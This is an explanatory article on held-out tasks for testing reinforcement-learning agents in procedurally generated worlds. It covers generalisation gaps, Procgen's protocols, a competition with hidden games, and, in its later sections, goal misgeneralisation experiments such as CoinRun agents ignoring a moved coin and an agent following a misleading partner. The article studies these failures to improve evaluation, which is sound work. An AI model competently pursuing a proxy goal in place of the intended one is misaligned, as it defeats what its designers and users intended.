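# Held-out probe tasks for testing general agents in procedurally generated worlds

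## What does it mean to hold out a task in a generated world?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program using rewards. The program, or agent, acts in an environment (usually a simulated one) and receives a numerical reward after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total. In a simple maze, for example, the agent sees the squares around it at each step and moves to a neighbouring one. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for any other move. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the exit or has made 500 moves. The total reward in an episode is the return, which in this maze is either 1 or 0. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing its next move from what it has observed. The policy is now nearly always a neural network, and training changes the network's weights to increase the return.

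Drawing mazes by hand is slow, so researchers write a program that uses random numbers to draw them. This is procedural generation, which *DiscoGen* (2026) describes as creating levels automatically, according to rules, instead of designing each one manually. The generator is the program together with the probability it gives to each maze it can produce. Each maze is a level, and the random number that starts the program, called the seed, usually determines the level completely. A task is slightly broader than a level because it includes the world, the goal and any co-players, which are other agents whose behaviour the tested agent has to cope with. In a maze with one fixed goal and no co-players, the level and the task are the same. A held-out task is one that researchers keep out of training so that they can test on it afterwards.

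### Memorised levels

For a long time, much research used Atari games and simulated robots and tested each policy in the same environment it was trained in, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Such a test can't distinguish between two very different policies that both earn a perfect score on a familiar maze. One looks for openings and avoids the dead ends it has already tried, while the other recognises the maze from its first few squares and replays a route that once led to the exit.

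An agent can score well on its training levels by memorising them. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 grid mazes containing objects to collect and objects to avoid. The best agents reached the maximum training reward in every condition, but their rewards on new mazes varied widely, and agents trained on only 10 mazes consistently did badly on new ones. The researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward with some probability, keeping the results fixed for each training maze. When that probability was one half, nothing an agent learned in one maze could help it in another. Agents with small training sets still scored close to the maximum on their training mazes, which only memory can explain. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*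 (2018) reports a similar result for a simulated throwing task, where models fitted randomised rewards perfectly in training but failed on the test set.

Behaviour memorised on one level can even hurt an agent's performance on others. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies trained on one level of a Zelda-like game scored near the maximum there but often scored lower than random button presses on other levels. Researchers had tried adding noise as a substitute for separate test levels, using random starting positions and "sticky" actions that sometimes repeat the previous move. Zhang and colleagues found that agents could overfit despite both, and that adding either one at test time did not necessarily reveal the overfitting.

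### The average over a generator

The remedy is to test on levels the agent has never visited, and Kirk and colleagues give the standard way of writing this down. Let *c* stand for the context: whatever determines which level the agent faces and stays fixed from the start of an episode to its end. In the maze, *c* is the seed. In a driving simulator it might be a list containing the town, the weather and the destination. Let *C* be the set of all contexts and *p(c)* the probability with which the generator produces *c*. For a policy π, *R(π, c)* is the expected return on that context, "expected" because both the policy and the world may involve chance. The policy's score on the whole generator is a weighted average:

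*R(π) = Σ p(c) · R(π, c)*, summed over every *c* in *C*.

To hold something out, a researcher picks a training set and a test set of contexts from *C*, rescales the probabilities within each so that they add up to one, and averages over each separately. The generalisation gap is the difference:

*Gap(π) = average of R(π, c) over the training contexts − average of R(π, c) over the test contexts.*

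The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no practice on the test contexts and no further training. It may still use what it observes during the episode. For example, a network with memory can find a dead end and not go back, and this counts as part of the policy.

Suppose an agent tries each of five training mazes and five held-out mazes ten times, with all mazes equally probable. Its return on a maze is the fraction of attempts in which it reaches the exit. On the training mazes it reaches the exit 10, 10, 9, 10 and 9 times, for an average return of 0.96. On the held-out mazes it succeeds 10, 9, 2, 9 and 0 times, for an average of 0.60. The gap is 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36.

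In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) generated mazes of 3 to 25 squares a side and let the agent see only the nine-by-nine patch around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, the agent averaged 92.1 on the training mazes and 68.1 on new ones, where 100 would mean always reaching the exit. With 16,000 training mazes, the averages were 99.2 and 87.5. The gap closed only at 128,000, with about 99.1 on both. It seems an agent needs a great many training mazes before it learns to solve mazes in general rather than memorizing the ones it has seen.

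The gap is useful, but it is a poor measure on its own. An agent that moves at random and finds a quarter of the exits will do so in both training and held-out mazes, so its gap is zero, as Kirk and colleagues warn. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes measuring a random agent's score, the "random floor", on both sets of levels and comparing the trained agent's average on each set with it. In heist, one of the games in the Procgen benchmark, longer training raised the return on training levels to 6.94, well above a floor of 3.54, but left the return on held-out levels unchanged, so the gap widened.

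A gap can also shrink for the wrong reason. Suppose a second agent scores 0.60 on the training mazes above and 0.55 on the held-out ones. Its gap of 0.05 looks far better than the first agent's 0.36, yet it finds fewer exits in new mazes. Kirk and colleagues see a case for preferring such an agent, because its training score better predicts its performance in use, but they recommend the gap only as a supplement to the test score. Comparing the training and held-out scores also assumes that the two sets of mazes are equally hard. If the held-out mazes happen to be smaller, the gap may vanish even though the agent has memorised a lot.

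Current systems still show gaps of this kind. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) compares success rates on twelve tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark for embodied agents, in a standard scene and a randomised one. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was not trained on the tasks, fell from 32.67% to 28.33%, while those of the two strongest specially trained policies fell by 15.00 and 33.88 percentage points. The paper's own system, which keeps lessons from earlier episodes in a memory, scored 52.00% in both scenes, though its training layouts had included randomised scenes.

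### Three grades of held-out task

The formula works for any choice of test contexts, but that choice determines what a good score is evidence for. Held-out tasks fall into roughly three grades.

The mildest kind of held-out task is a **fresh level**, made by running the same generator with a new seed. A researcher may train on a few hundred seeds and test on the generator's full range, or train on the full range except for a handful of seeds kept for testing. Kirk and colleagues regard the second approach as a weak test that checks for little beyond memorisation. In both cases, the test levels are a random sample from *p(c)*, so the agent's average score on them estimates its average over everything the generator produces, with an error that can be calculated. If an agent solves 600 of 1,000 fresh mazes, with one attempt at each, its true success rate on that generator is about 0.60, with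 a standard error of about 0.015. This estimate applies only to that generator with those probabilities, and doubling the share of large mazes would change the success rate of the same policy. A new seed also doesn't always produce a new maze. There are few possible mazes of a very small size, so the generator will sometimes repeat one from the training set.

A **withheld combination** is a more demanding test. Every part of the task occurs in training, but the researcher filters out the combination used in the test. Kirk and colleagues give an example from simulated physics. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The test sets both to 0.5, so the agent has trained with each value but never with both together. Success supports the claim that the policy can recombine what it has learned,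 at least for these parts and for combinations about as unusual as the tested ones.

The strength of that claim depends on how much the filter removed. In the physics example it removed a whole region, so the agent never had a chance to learn that the two quantities can vary together. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) used a much narrower filter for XLand, a large space of generated three-dimensional games. The filter rejected any training game that matched a test game, even if the match appeared only after swapping the colours of objects. That rules out memorising the test games, but close relatives of a test game could remain in training, and the closer they are, the more the test resembles one on fresh levels.

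A researcher can hold out a combination of features only if the generator has a separate control for each one. Many generators accept only a seed. Kirk and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, because researchers then can't test one kind of variation at a time without labelling the levels or taking the generator apart. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) criticizes Procgen and several similar benchmarks for the same reason, and instead uses CARL, which lets the user set the features of each environment directly.

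An **out-of-distribution task** is one that the training generator cannot produce, or produces so rarely that it makes no difference. For example, a maze generator may be able to draw one long spiral corridor but never do so in a billion attempts. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, observes that as the space of possible environments grows, random sampling becomes less likely to hit any specific instance. A common out-of-distribution test uses mazes larger than any in training. *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (2016) used 1,000 training maps, 1,000 unseen maps of the same sizes, which are the mildest kind of held-out test, and 1,000 larger maps.

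Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to handle values wholly outside the training range, and they think success there requires something more, such as prior knowledge built into the agent. *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports one such success, in which an agent trained on 100 mazes of up to 13 by 13 squares found more than 90% of its targets in bigger ones. This shows that the policy can cope with those mazes, and perhaps with others that differ from the training mazes in the same way and by no more. It is hardest to generalise from the most severe kind of test, a hand-built probe task designed to test one particular ability. Maze size can at least be increased step by step, but a probe task may not belong to any such series. It also has no *p(c)*, so its score does not estimate performance on any wider population of tasks.

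### An average and a single case

Suppose tests on fresh levels have established that the agent's average return over the generator is 0.60. That average is a reasonable forecast for a maze the generator picks at random, but it gives little basis for predicting the result in a particular maze. An agent would average 0.60 if it succeeded six times in ten in every maze, and also if it always solved 60% of the mazes and never solved the rest. The invented agent above was closer to the second case, with held-out returns of 1.0, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.0, none near 0.60.

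A higher average return limits how common failures can be, but does not identify the levels on which the agent fails. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an average of 0.99 guarantees that levels on which the agent always fails make up at most 1% of those the generator produces. With 2³² equally probable seeds, certain failure on one level lowers the average by less than one part in four billion, which no realistic test would detect. If the situation in question lies outside *C*, its probability is zero and the agent's return there does not affect the average.

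Solve rates can vary widely even across a short list of similar puzzles. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports results for individual hand-designed puzzles in Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets. On twelve of them, agents trained with ACCEL, which makes new training levels by editing old ones, have an average solve rate of about 0.65, with rates on individual puzzles ranging from 0.00 to 1.00.

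The same difficulty arises outside games. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note that the language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. They call this figure "hardly informative about individual instances", even when one problem is known to be very easy and another very hard. They instead rate each problem on 18 scales of what it demands, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge, and predict success from those ratings. For the 15 language models they studied, this method predicted success on individual problems better than rival methods did, especially on new kinds of task. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), a paper on predicting whether coding agents will succeed at particular tasks, uses an agent's plain average as its baseline, which gives the agent the same probability of success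 on every held-out task, however easy or hard.

A large enough random sample from a generator is sufficient to predict an agent's average performance over that generator. Predicting its performance in one particular new situation also requires a reason to think that the situation resembles the tested ones in whatever respects affect the policy's behavior, and more samples from the same generator can't provide that reason.

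## What do Procgen's training and test levels measure?

Procgen is a set of 16 small video games, each with its own level generator. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI released it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), along with a standard way to train and test agents. In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps from the left edge of a level to a coin at the far right, avoiding saws, enemies and chasms. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In Heist, a thief gathers coloured keys to reach a locked gem, and in BigFish, a small fish grows by eating smaller ones. In every game, the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions. Each level's seed determines everything that happens in it apart from the agent's actions. The same actions on the same level therefore always have the same result, so an agent that has memorised a successful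 route can always reuse it on that level.

### From seed to score

The researcher first chooses the generator's easy or hard mode, though individual levels vary a lot in difficulty within each. In easy mode the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about three hours on one graphics processor. In hard mode it trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which takes about a day. That is 125,000 steps per level in easy mode and 400,000 in hard mode, which gives the agent plenty of time to memorise the levels. The researcher then stops the training, runs the agent on levels from the generator's full range and averages the returns. The researcher repeats this with a new agent for each game, so a complete Procgen result comes from 16 agents that have each played only one game.

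A perfect episode is worth 10 in CoinRun and 40 in BigFish, so raw returns don't average sensibly across games. Cobbe and colleagues convert each average return *R* into a normalised score:

*R*<sub>norm</sub> = (*R* − *R*<sub>min</sub>) / (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>min</sub>)

In Procgen, *R*<sub>min</sub> is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest attainable return where that is known, and an estimate elsewhere. For StarPilot and FruitBot, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the score of an agent trained for 8 billion steps.

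In CoinRun's easy mode, *R*<sub>min</sub> is 5 and *R*<sub>max</sub> is 10. Keshari trained agents for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual budget, and they averaged 5.72 on held-out levels. Their normalised score is (5.72 − 5) / (10 − 5), or 0.14. Although 5.72 is more than half the maximum, an agent that can't see the game scores nearly as much, presumably because running right and jumping often reaches the coin. Pressing buttons at random earned 3.28, a normalised score of −0.34, so zero on this scale is some way above chance.

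### More levels, smaller gap

Cobbe and colleagues tested how many levels an agent needs before its training score is a fair guide to its score on new ones. For each game, they trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps per set. Agents trained on small sets overfitted badly in almost every game. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels, 20 times the number the researchers recommend for hard mode.

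Procgen's standard training set has 500 levels, a size chosen deliberately because it is near the point where generalisation begins to take effect. The generator could supply 10,000 levels just as easily, and for many games that alone would remove most of the gap between training and test performance. The standard split therefore measures how well a training method generalises when the researcher limits the number of training levels.

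In these experiments, once the training set passed a certain size, agents in many games scored higher on their training levels as the number of levels grew, although they had more to memorise. In ordinary supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, a larger training set usually lowers the training score. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set acts as an unplanned curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others. Training and test scores therefore both change as the training set grows. In a few games, the gap between them at 500 levels was small only because the agents scored poorly on both.

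A second experiment fixed the order of the levels. The agent always began on the first level, moved to the next if it succeeded, and started over from the first if it failed, which roughly imitates training on an Atari game. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the levels at test time, the scores collapsed. The agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, although a training curve alone would have looked like steady progress.

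### Which levels count as new?

Testing on the generator's full range means a training level can, in principle, appear in the test. Some later studies rule this out. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a protocol that uses levels 0 to 199 for training and all levels from 200 up for testing.

Excluding the training levels from the test makes practically no difference when the test covers the full range of seeds. If a game has 2³² equally likely seeds, one of the 200 training levels will come up about once in 21 million test episodes. The exclusion matters when the test range is short. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on its training levels and 0.5 on new ones, and the test draws from levels 0 to 999. A fifth of the test levels are then training levels, so the average score is 0.58 instead of 0.5.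 Even with the training seeds excluded, some layouts will recur under other seeds, such as those of Procgen's smallest mazes, which are 3 by 3 squares.

Other choices that papers seldom discuss can matter far more, such as how the tester selects the agent's actions. The networks in most Procgen studies give each action a probability, and the tester can either draw an action at random according to those probabilities or always take the most likely one. Keshari tested the same trained networks both ways on the same held-out levels of Miner, a digging game. Drawing actions gave an average return of 5.93, while taking the most likely action gave 0.60, which is below the 1.17 scored by random play. This may be because an agent that always takes its most likely action can get stuck repeating a failing move, and a little randomness would free it.

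Keshari also examined the published code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven draw actions at random for agents of this type, though nine don't set this explicitly when testing. Six report a running average collected while the agent was still learning, which doesn't measure the performance of any single finished agent. The conclusion can also depend on which test levels are drawn. When Keshari compared two network designs on Heist using three different draws of test levels, the p-value for the difference in held-out return ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

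### A competition with hidden games

Researchers can also overfit by adjusting their methods until they suit Procgen's 16 familiar games, and fresh levels don't protect against this. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers of a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference tried to guard against it. They made four new games, Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone, and never gave entrants access to them. Entrants submitted training code instead of trained agents, and the organisers ran the code on each game for 8 million steps, with a limit of two hours on one graphics processor.

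After a warm-up on CoinRun, the first round used three public games and one hidden game, Caterpillar, which counted for half the score. The second round used six public games and all four hidden ones, and the hidden games again counted for half. It also introduced the limit of 200 training levels per game and tested agents on 1,000 random levels. The ten best teams went on to a final on all 20 games, which had two tracks. One kept the 200-level limit to measure generalisation. The other allowed unlimited levels to measure how much an agent could learn in 8 million steps.

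A team called TRI won both, with a mean normalised score of 0.608 with 200 levels and 0.768 with unlimited levels. The organisers' baseline scored 0.200 and 0.370. All these figures are a little high because each final score was the best of three runs. TRI used Phasic Policy Gradient, an extension of the baseline's algorithm, PPO, and randomly shifted the images during part of the training. The runner-up on generalisation, MSRL, used ordinary PPO and reached 0.529 by penalising large network weights and carefully tuning the network's size and the training settings, so a large part of the gap between the baseline and the winner was not due to a new algorithm.

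The teams also ranked differently on the two tracks. MSRL came second with 200 levels but seventh with unlimited levels, while the entrant who came second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200. Learning quickly from many levels is evidently a different strength from generalising from a few.

The organisers trained agents on each hidden game before testing them on it. For Hovercraft, they trained a new agent on 200 levels and then tested it on other levels. The result is good evidence that the winning training methods work beyond the games their designers had tuned them on, but it doesn't show how a finished policy would perform in an unfamiliar game.

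### Levels that the network can recognise

The standard split fixes the number of training levels but not how often the agent visits each one. In most studies, the agent visits them all equally often. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with prioritised level replay, a method that favours levels on which the agent predicts its own return badly. The concern behind this method is that when the network predicts the return very accurately on a level, it may be doing so by recognising the level.

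A bound from earlier theoretical work connects recognition with the generalisation gap:

Gap ≤ √( (2*D*² / |*L*|) × MI )

Here |*L*| is the number of training levels and *D* is the width of the range in which expected returns lie. MI is the mutual information between the policy and the identity of the training levels, roughly how much an observer could learn from the agent's behavior about which level it is on. The upper bound on the gap is lower when there are more training levels or when MI is smaller.

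To measure recognition, Garcin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the current level, out of 200, from the network's internal response to a single picture. The classifier was right 49% of the time after equal sampling and 34% after prioritised replay, compared with 0.5% for guessing. A third method, which chose levels specifically to reduce recognition, lowered the classifier's accuracy to 23%. It also produced the smallest gap, but that did not make up for the harm it did to training. Prioritised replay worked better overall, with a smaller gap than equal sampling and higher scores on levels excluded from training.

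The method helped more in some games than in others. In BigFish the classifier's accuracy fell from 80% to under 20%, and the gap shrank noticeably. In Maze the accuracy stayed above 80% whatever the sampling method, and the gap hardly changed, probably because Maze shows the agent the whole layout from the start. The layout identifies the level, but the agent can't learn to ignore it because it needs the layout to find the cheese. Many BigFish levels look alike, and some can be identified by an irrelevant background. Jiang had likewise found that prioritised replay significantly reduced the gap in 7 of the 16 games, and in 10 when combined with a method that alters the images the agent sees.

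Adding generated training levels helps if they keep the regularities that matter in the test, and can do harm if they don't. Garcin and colleagues studied this in a grid world because Procgen accepts only a seed. They started from 512 levels in which patches of moss and lava gave clues to where the goal was. Existing methods that placed or edited tiles at random produced levels without this pattern. Agents trained with those methods had small gaps between their performance on the original training levels and on held-out levels, but only because they did badly on both. A generator that had learned to imitate the 512 originals led to returns on held-out levels 1.25 times those of the next best method.

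### Procgen in 2026

Researchers still use Procgen, though often only part of it. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) follows the 500-level hard protocol but reports results for only four games. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) covers all 16 games but tests its agents on the same 200 levels they trained on, half of them easy and half hard, so its results measure only how well the agents learned those levels.

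Other work adapts models first built for other purposes. Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024), in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, took a language model that accepts images and trained it on data from several fields, including 320,000 Procgen episodes played by expert agents. After some reinforcement learning, the model reached 44% of the experts' score. *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open Ended Action Environments* (2025) adapts models made for controlling robots. It fills in zeros for the robot's joint positions and rounds some models' outputs to the nearest Procgen action.

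*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on seven Procgen games in easy mode: BigFish, Chaser, CoinRun, Jumper, Maze, Miner and Ninja. Each game had 20 test levels, and the models played each level eight times. The main score is an interquartile mean, calculated here by dropping the highest and lowest of the seven games' normalised scores, averaging the rest and multiplying by 100. Claude Opus-5, working alone, did best with 32.75. GPT-5.6-sol scored 23.20, Kimi K3 13.11 and Qwen3.6-27B 5.58. The paper's own method, in which a planning model and an acting model settle disagreements about what is on the screen, scored at most 25.75, with Opus-5 as the planner and the smaller Sonnet-5 as the actor.

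These numbers are based on Procgen's levels and normalisation constants, but the test is different. The prompts explain each game's rules to the models, whereas a conventional agent has to discover the rules from its rewards. The models in the main comparison had no Procgen training in the study, so they have no training levels and no gap between training and test scores. The researchers also fine-tuned some smaller models on demonstrations from levels 0 to 49, and the best of these scored 9.12.

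An episode also ends after 160 actions. An agent whose fish is still growing at that point keeps the reward it has earned, but the normalisation compares its return with that of an agent that had time to finish, so slow games lower the scores.

The test uses levels 100 to 119, which are new to the fine-tuned models but belong to the easy-mode training set under the usual numbering. Anyone who ran a standard Procgen agent on those 20 levels for comparison would be testing it on levels it had practised.

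Twenty levels is also a small sample. Suppose a model always solves half the levels of a game and never solves the rest. The standard error of its success rate is then about 0.11, and playing each level eight times does not reduce it. In CoinRun and Maze, where scores from 5 to 10 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard error of the normalised score is about 0.22. With 1,000 levels, as in the 2020 competition, that would fall to about 0.03. Averaging over several games also reduces the error, but a small difference between two models in a single game is weak evidence that one is better.

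### New layouts, old rules

A new Procgen level can differ from the training levels in its layout, its artwork, and where and when enemies appear. In BossFight, the boss's health and sequence of attacks also vary. The controls, physics, sources of reward and goal of the game never change. Testing on new levels can rule out plain memorisation, but it cannot show that the agent would adjust if boulders fell more slowly or if a key opened a lock of another colour.

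A subtler problem is that the generator puts the same patterns in training and test levels. In Leaper, where the player crosses a road and then a river, levels with more lanes of traffic also tend to have more lanes of water. In Climber, the highest platform always has a star on it. An agent may learn to rely on such a pattern instead of what it sees, and testing it on more new levels won't expose this. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so agents that have learned to reach the coin get the same score as agents that have only learned to run right, unless the coin is moved.

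## Can an agent pass the held-out levels and still pursue the wrong goal?

CoinRun's generator puts the coin at the far right in both training and held-out levels, so scores on either set can't distinguish an agent that heads for the coin from one that heads for the end of the level. Cobbe and colleagues made the game easy enough that existing algorithms, given enough levels and training time, learn to play all of it almost perfectly. An agent can therefore score close to the maximum on held-out levels without learning anything about coins.

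This failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that merely happened to coincide with the intended one in training. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally or desire it. The failure doesn't require a badly chosen reward either, as CoinRun shows, since its designers wanted agents to collect coins and rewarded them for exactly that.

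### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to distinguish between the two goals. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain how an AI system can draw the wrong general lesson from its training.

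The scores on these levels are easy to misread, because an agent that just runs right will often bump into the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and their agents did only somewhat better than that. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs, the agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

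### Why more held-out levels don't help

As before, let *R(π, c)* be the expected return of policy π on level *c*, with the reward for reaching the coin. Let *R′(π, c)* be the return the same policy would get if the reward were for reaching the end. Every level the generator can produce has its coin at the end, so any run that earns one reward also earns the other:

*R(π, c) = R′(π, c)* for every policy π and every *c* with *p(c)* > 0.

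Now draw any number of test levels *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>n</sub> from the generator and take the average:

(1/*n*) Σ *R(π, c*<sub>i</sub>*)* = (1/*n*) Σ *R′(π, c*<sub>i</sub>*)*.

Adding test levels doesn't help, because the two averages stay equal. Watching recordings of the agent doesn't help either, because each run on these levels scores the same on both measures.

The training algorithm receives only observations and rewards, and these would have been identical if the designers had rewarded agents for reaching the end. With the same random numbers, training would have produced the same network. The agent's goal therefore depends on what is easier for the network to learn, not on what the designers intended.

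Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The two rewards can assign policies different values, as long as the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. If the rival goal calls for very different behaviour outside training, a method that could produce any agent optimal in training could produce one that pursues the rival goal in new situations. The theorem shows that this is possible but not how likely it is, and real training methods favour some solutions over others.

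### Each probe tests for a particular rival

A test can separate two goals only on a level where their rewards differ, and the CoinRun generator never produces such a level. Someone has to build it, and to do that they usually have to suspect the rival goal first. Langosco and colleagues suspected that agents were heading for the end of the level rather than the coin, and moving the coin was a good test of that. But it couldn't distinguish agents that were running to the final wall from agents that were just running right, since both end up in the same place.

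To find out, they built another probe, with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". In the same training run, the network's critic, which predicts future reward and guides the policy during training, had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its predictions were highest when the agent was at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them in a comparison using 950 images.

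Langosco and colleagues also tried two changes to Procgen's Maze. In one, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In the other, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the line to get there. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines. The training reward was consistent with both "find yellow things" and "find lines", so evaluators need another source for what the designers intended.

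In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape generally mattered more than colour to agents trained to find coloured shapes in mazes, the reverse of the result with the gem. They trained 108 agents, some with one goal and others with two in succession, and tested each on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the second no longer rewarded them.

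The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs of objects to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. For the remaining quarter, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of cases. They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. When they fitted this model only to agents with one stage of training, it still made good predictions for agents with two.

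This is encouraging for predicting behaviour in untested situations. Because the researchers test every pair, they also don't have to guess which rival object an agent will prefer. But they still have to choose which features vary, and scores based on colour and shape would hardly reveal an agent's preference for a particular corner. The results also come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent.

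Another option is to look for the rival goal inside the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies in the form of decision trees, which a person can read. One was trained in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Reading the tree showed that the policy had not learned the general task, and tests with the goal or the lava in new places confirmed this. A reader can therefore find a shortcut first and then design a probe for it. This is much harder with networks like those in Brown and Young's study, which have 4.8 million weights.

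### Wrong goal or lack of ability?

When the goal or the lava moved, the tree-based agent got stuck, which looks more like a lack of ability than a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrate the difference in their slides with the CoinRun agent. Its skills may no longer carry over to new levels if the image contrast changes, but if only the coin moves, it still plays well and goes to the wrong place.

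Shah and colleagues found both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit five coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world with generated obstacles, and the correct order changed from episode to episode. In training, it often had a partner that knew the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it moved around as skilfully as before but followed the partner and kept incurring penalties. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received. Testing it in new landscapes with the usual partner would not have exposed this second failure, because the failure depended on how the partner behaved.

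To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as low reward combined with a path that is better explained by pursuit of some goal than by a fixed set of reactions. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the walker was pursuing a goal when the paths led straight to the goal's old position, and 0.0674 when they wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be.

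Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They count an agent as capable if a little extra training or some other quick adjustment would let it do the task well. The CoinRun agent probably qualifies, since it already runs, jumps and avoids enemies. Without this requirement, an agent that couldn't see the coin might count as having the wrong goal. However, "a little" is vague, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

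### When more varied training is enough

Varying the training levels, sometimes only slightly, can remove the ambiguity. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and that larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues found that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over only the last 20% of each level.

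The maze needed much more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, although by then going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

Another of their experiments, adapted from Heist, shows that the rival goal needn't match the intended one exactly. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game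 displays in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting was easier to learn because the agent comes across keys more often than it earns rewards.

The variation missing from training may also be in episode length rather than level layout. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid game to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields earned no reward but protected the agents. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was useful. When tested for 200 steps, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

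In all these cases the researchers knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues see the need for this knowledge as the main difficulty with relying on variety, because any training environment has many features that never change and its designers may not notice them all. The 2023 *CoinRun* paper reports a method that needs less information. Its agent kept learning in levels with moved coins and learned to pursue the coin without receiving any rewards there, though someone still had to supply those levels.

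### How rare can the separating levels be?

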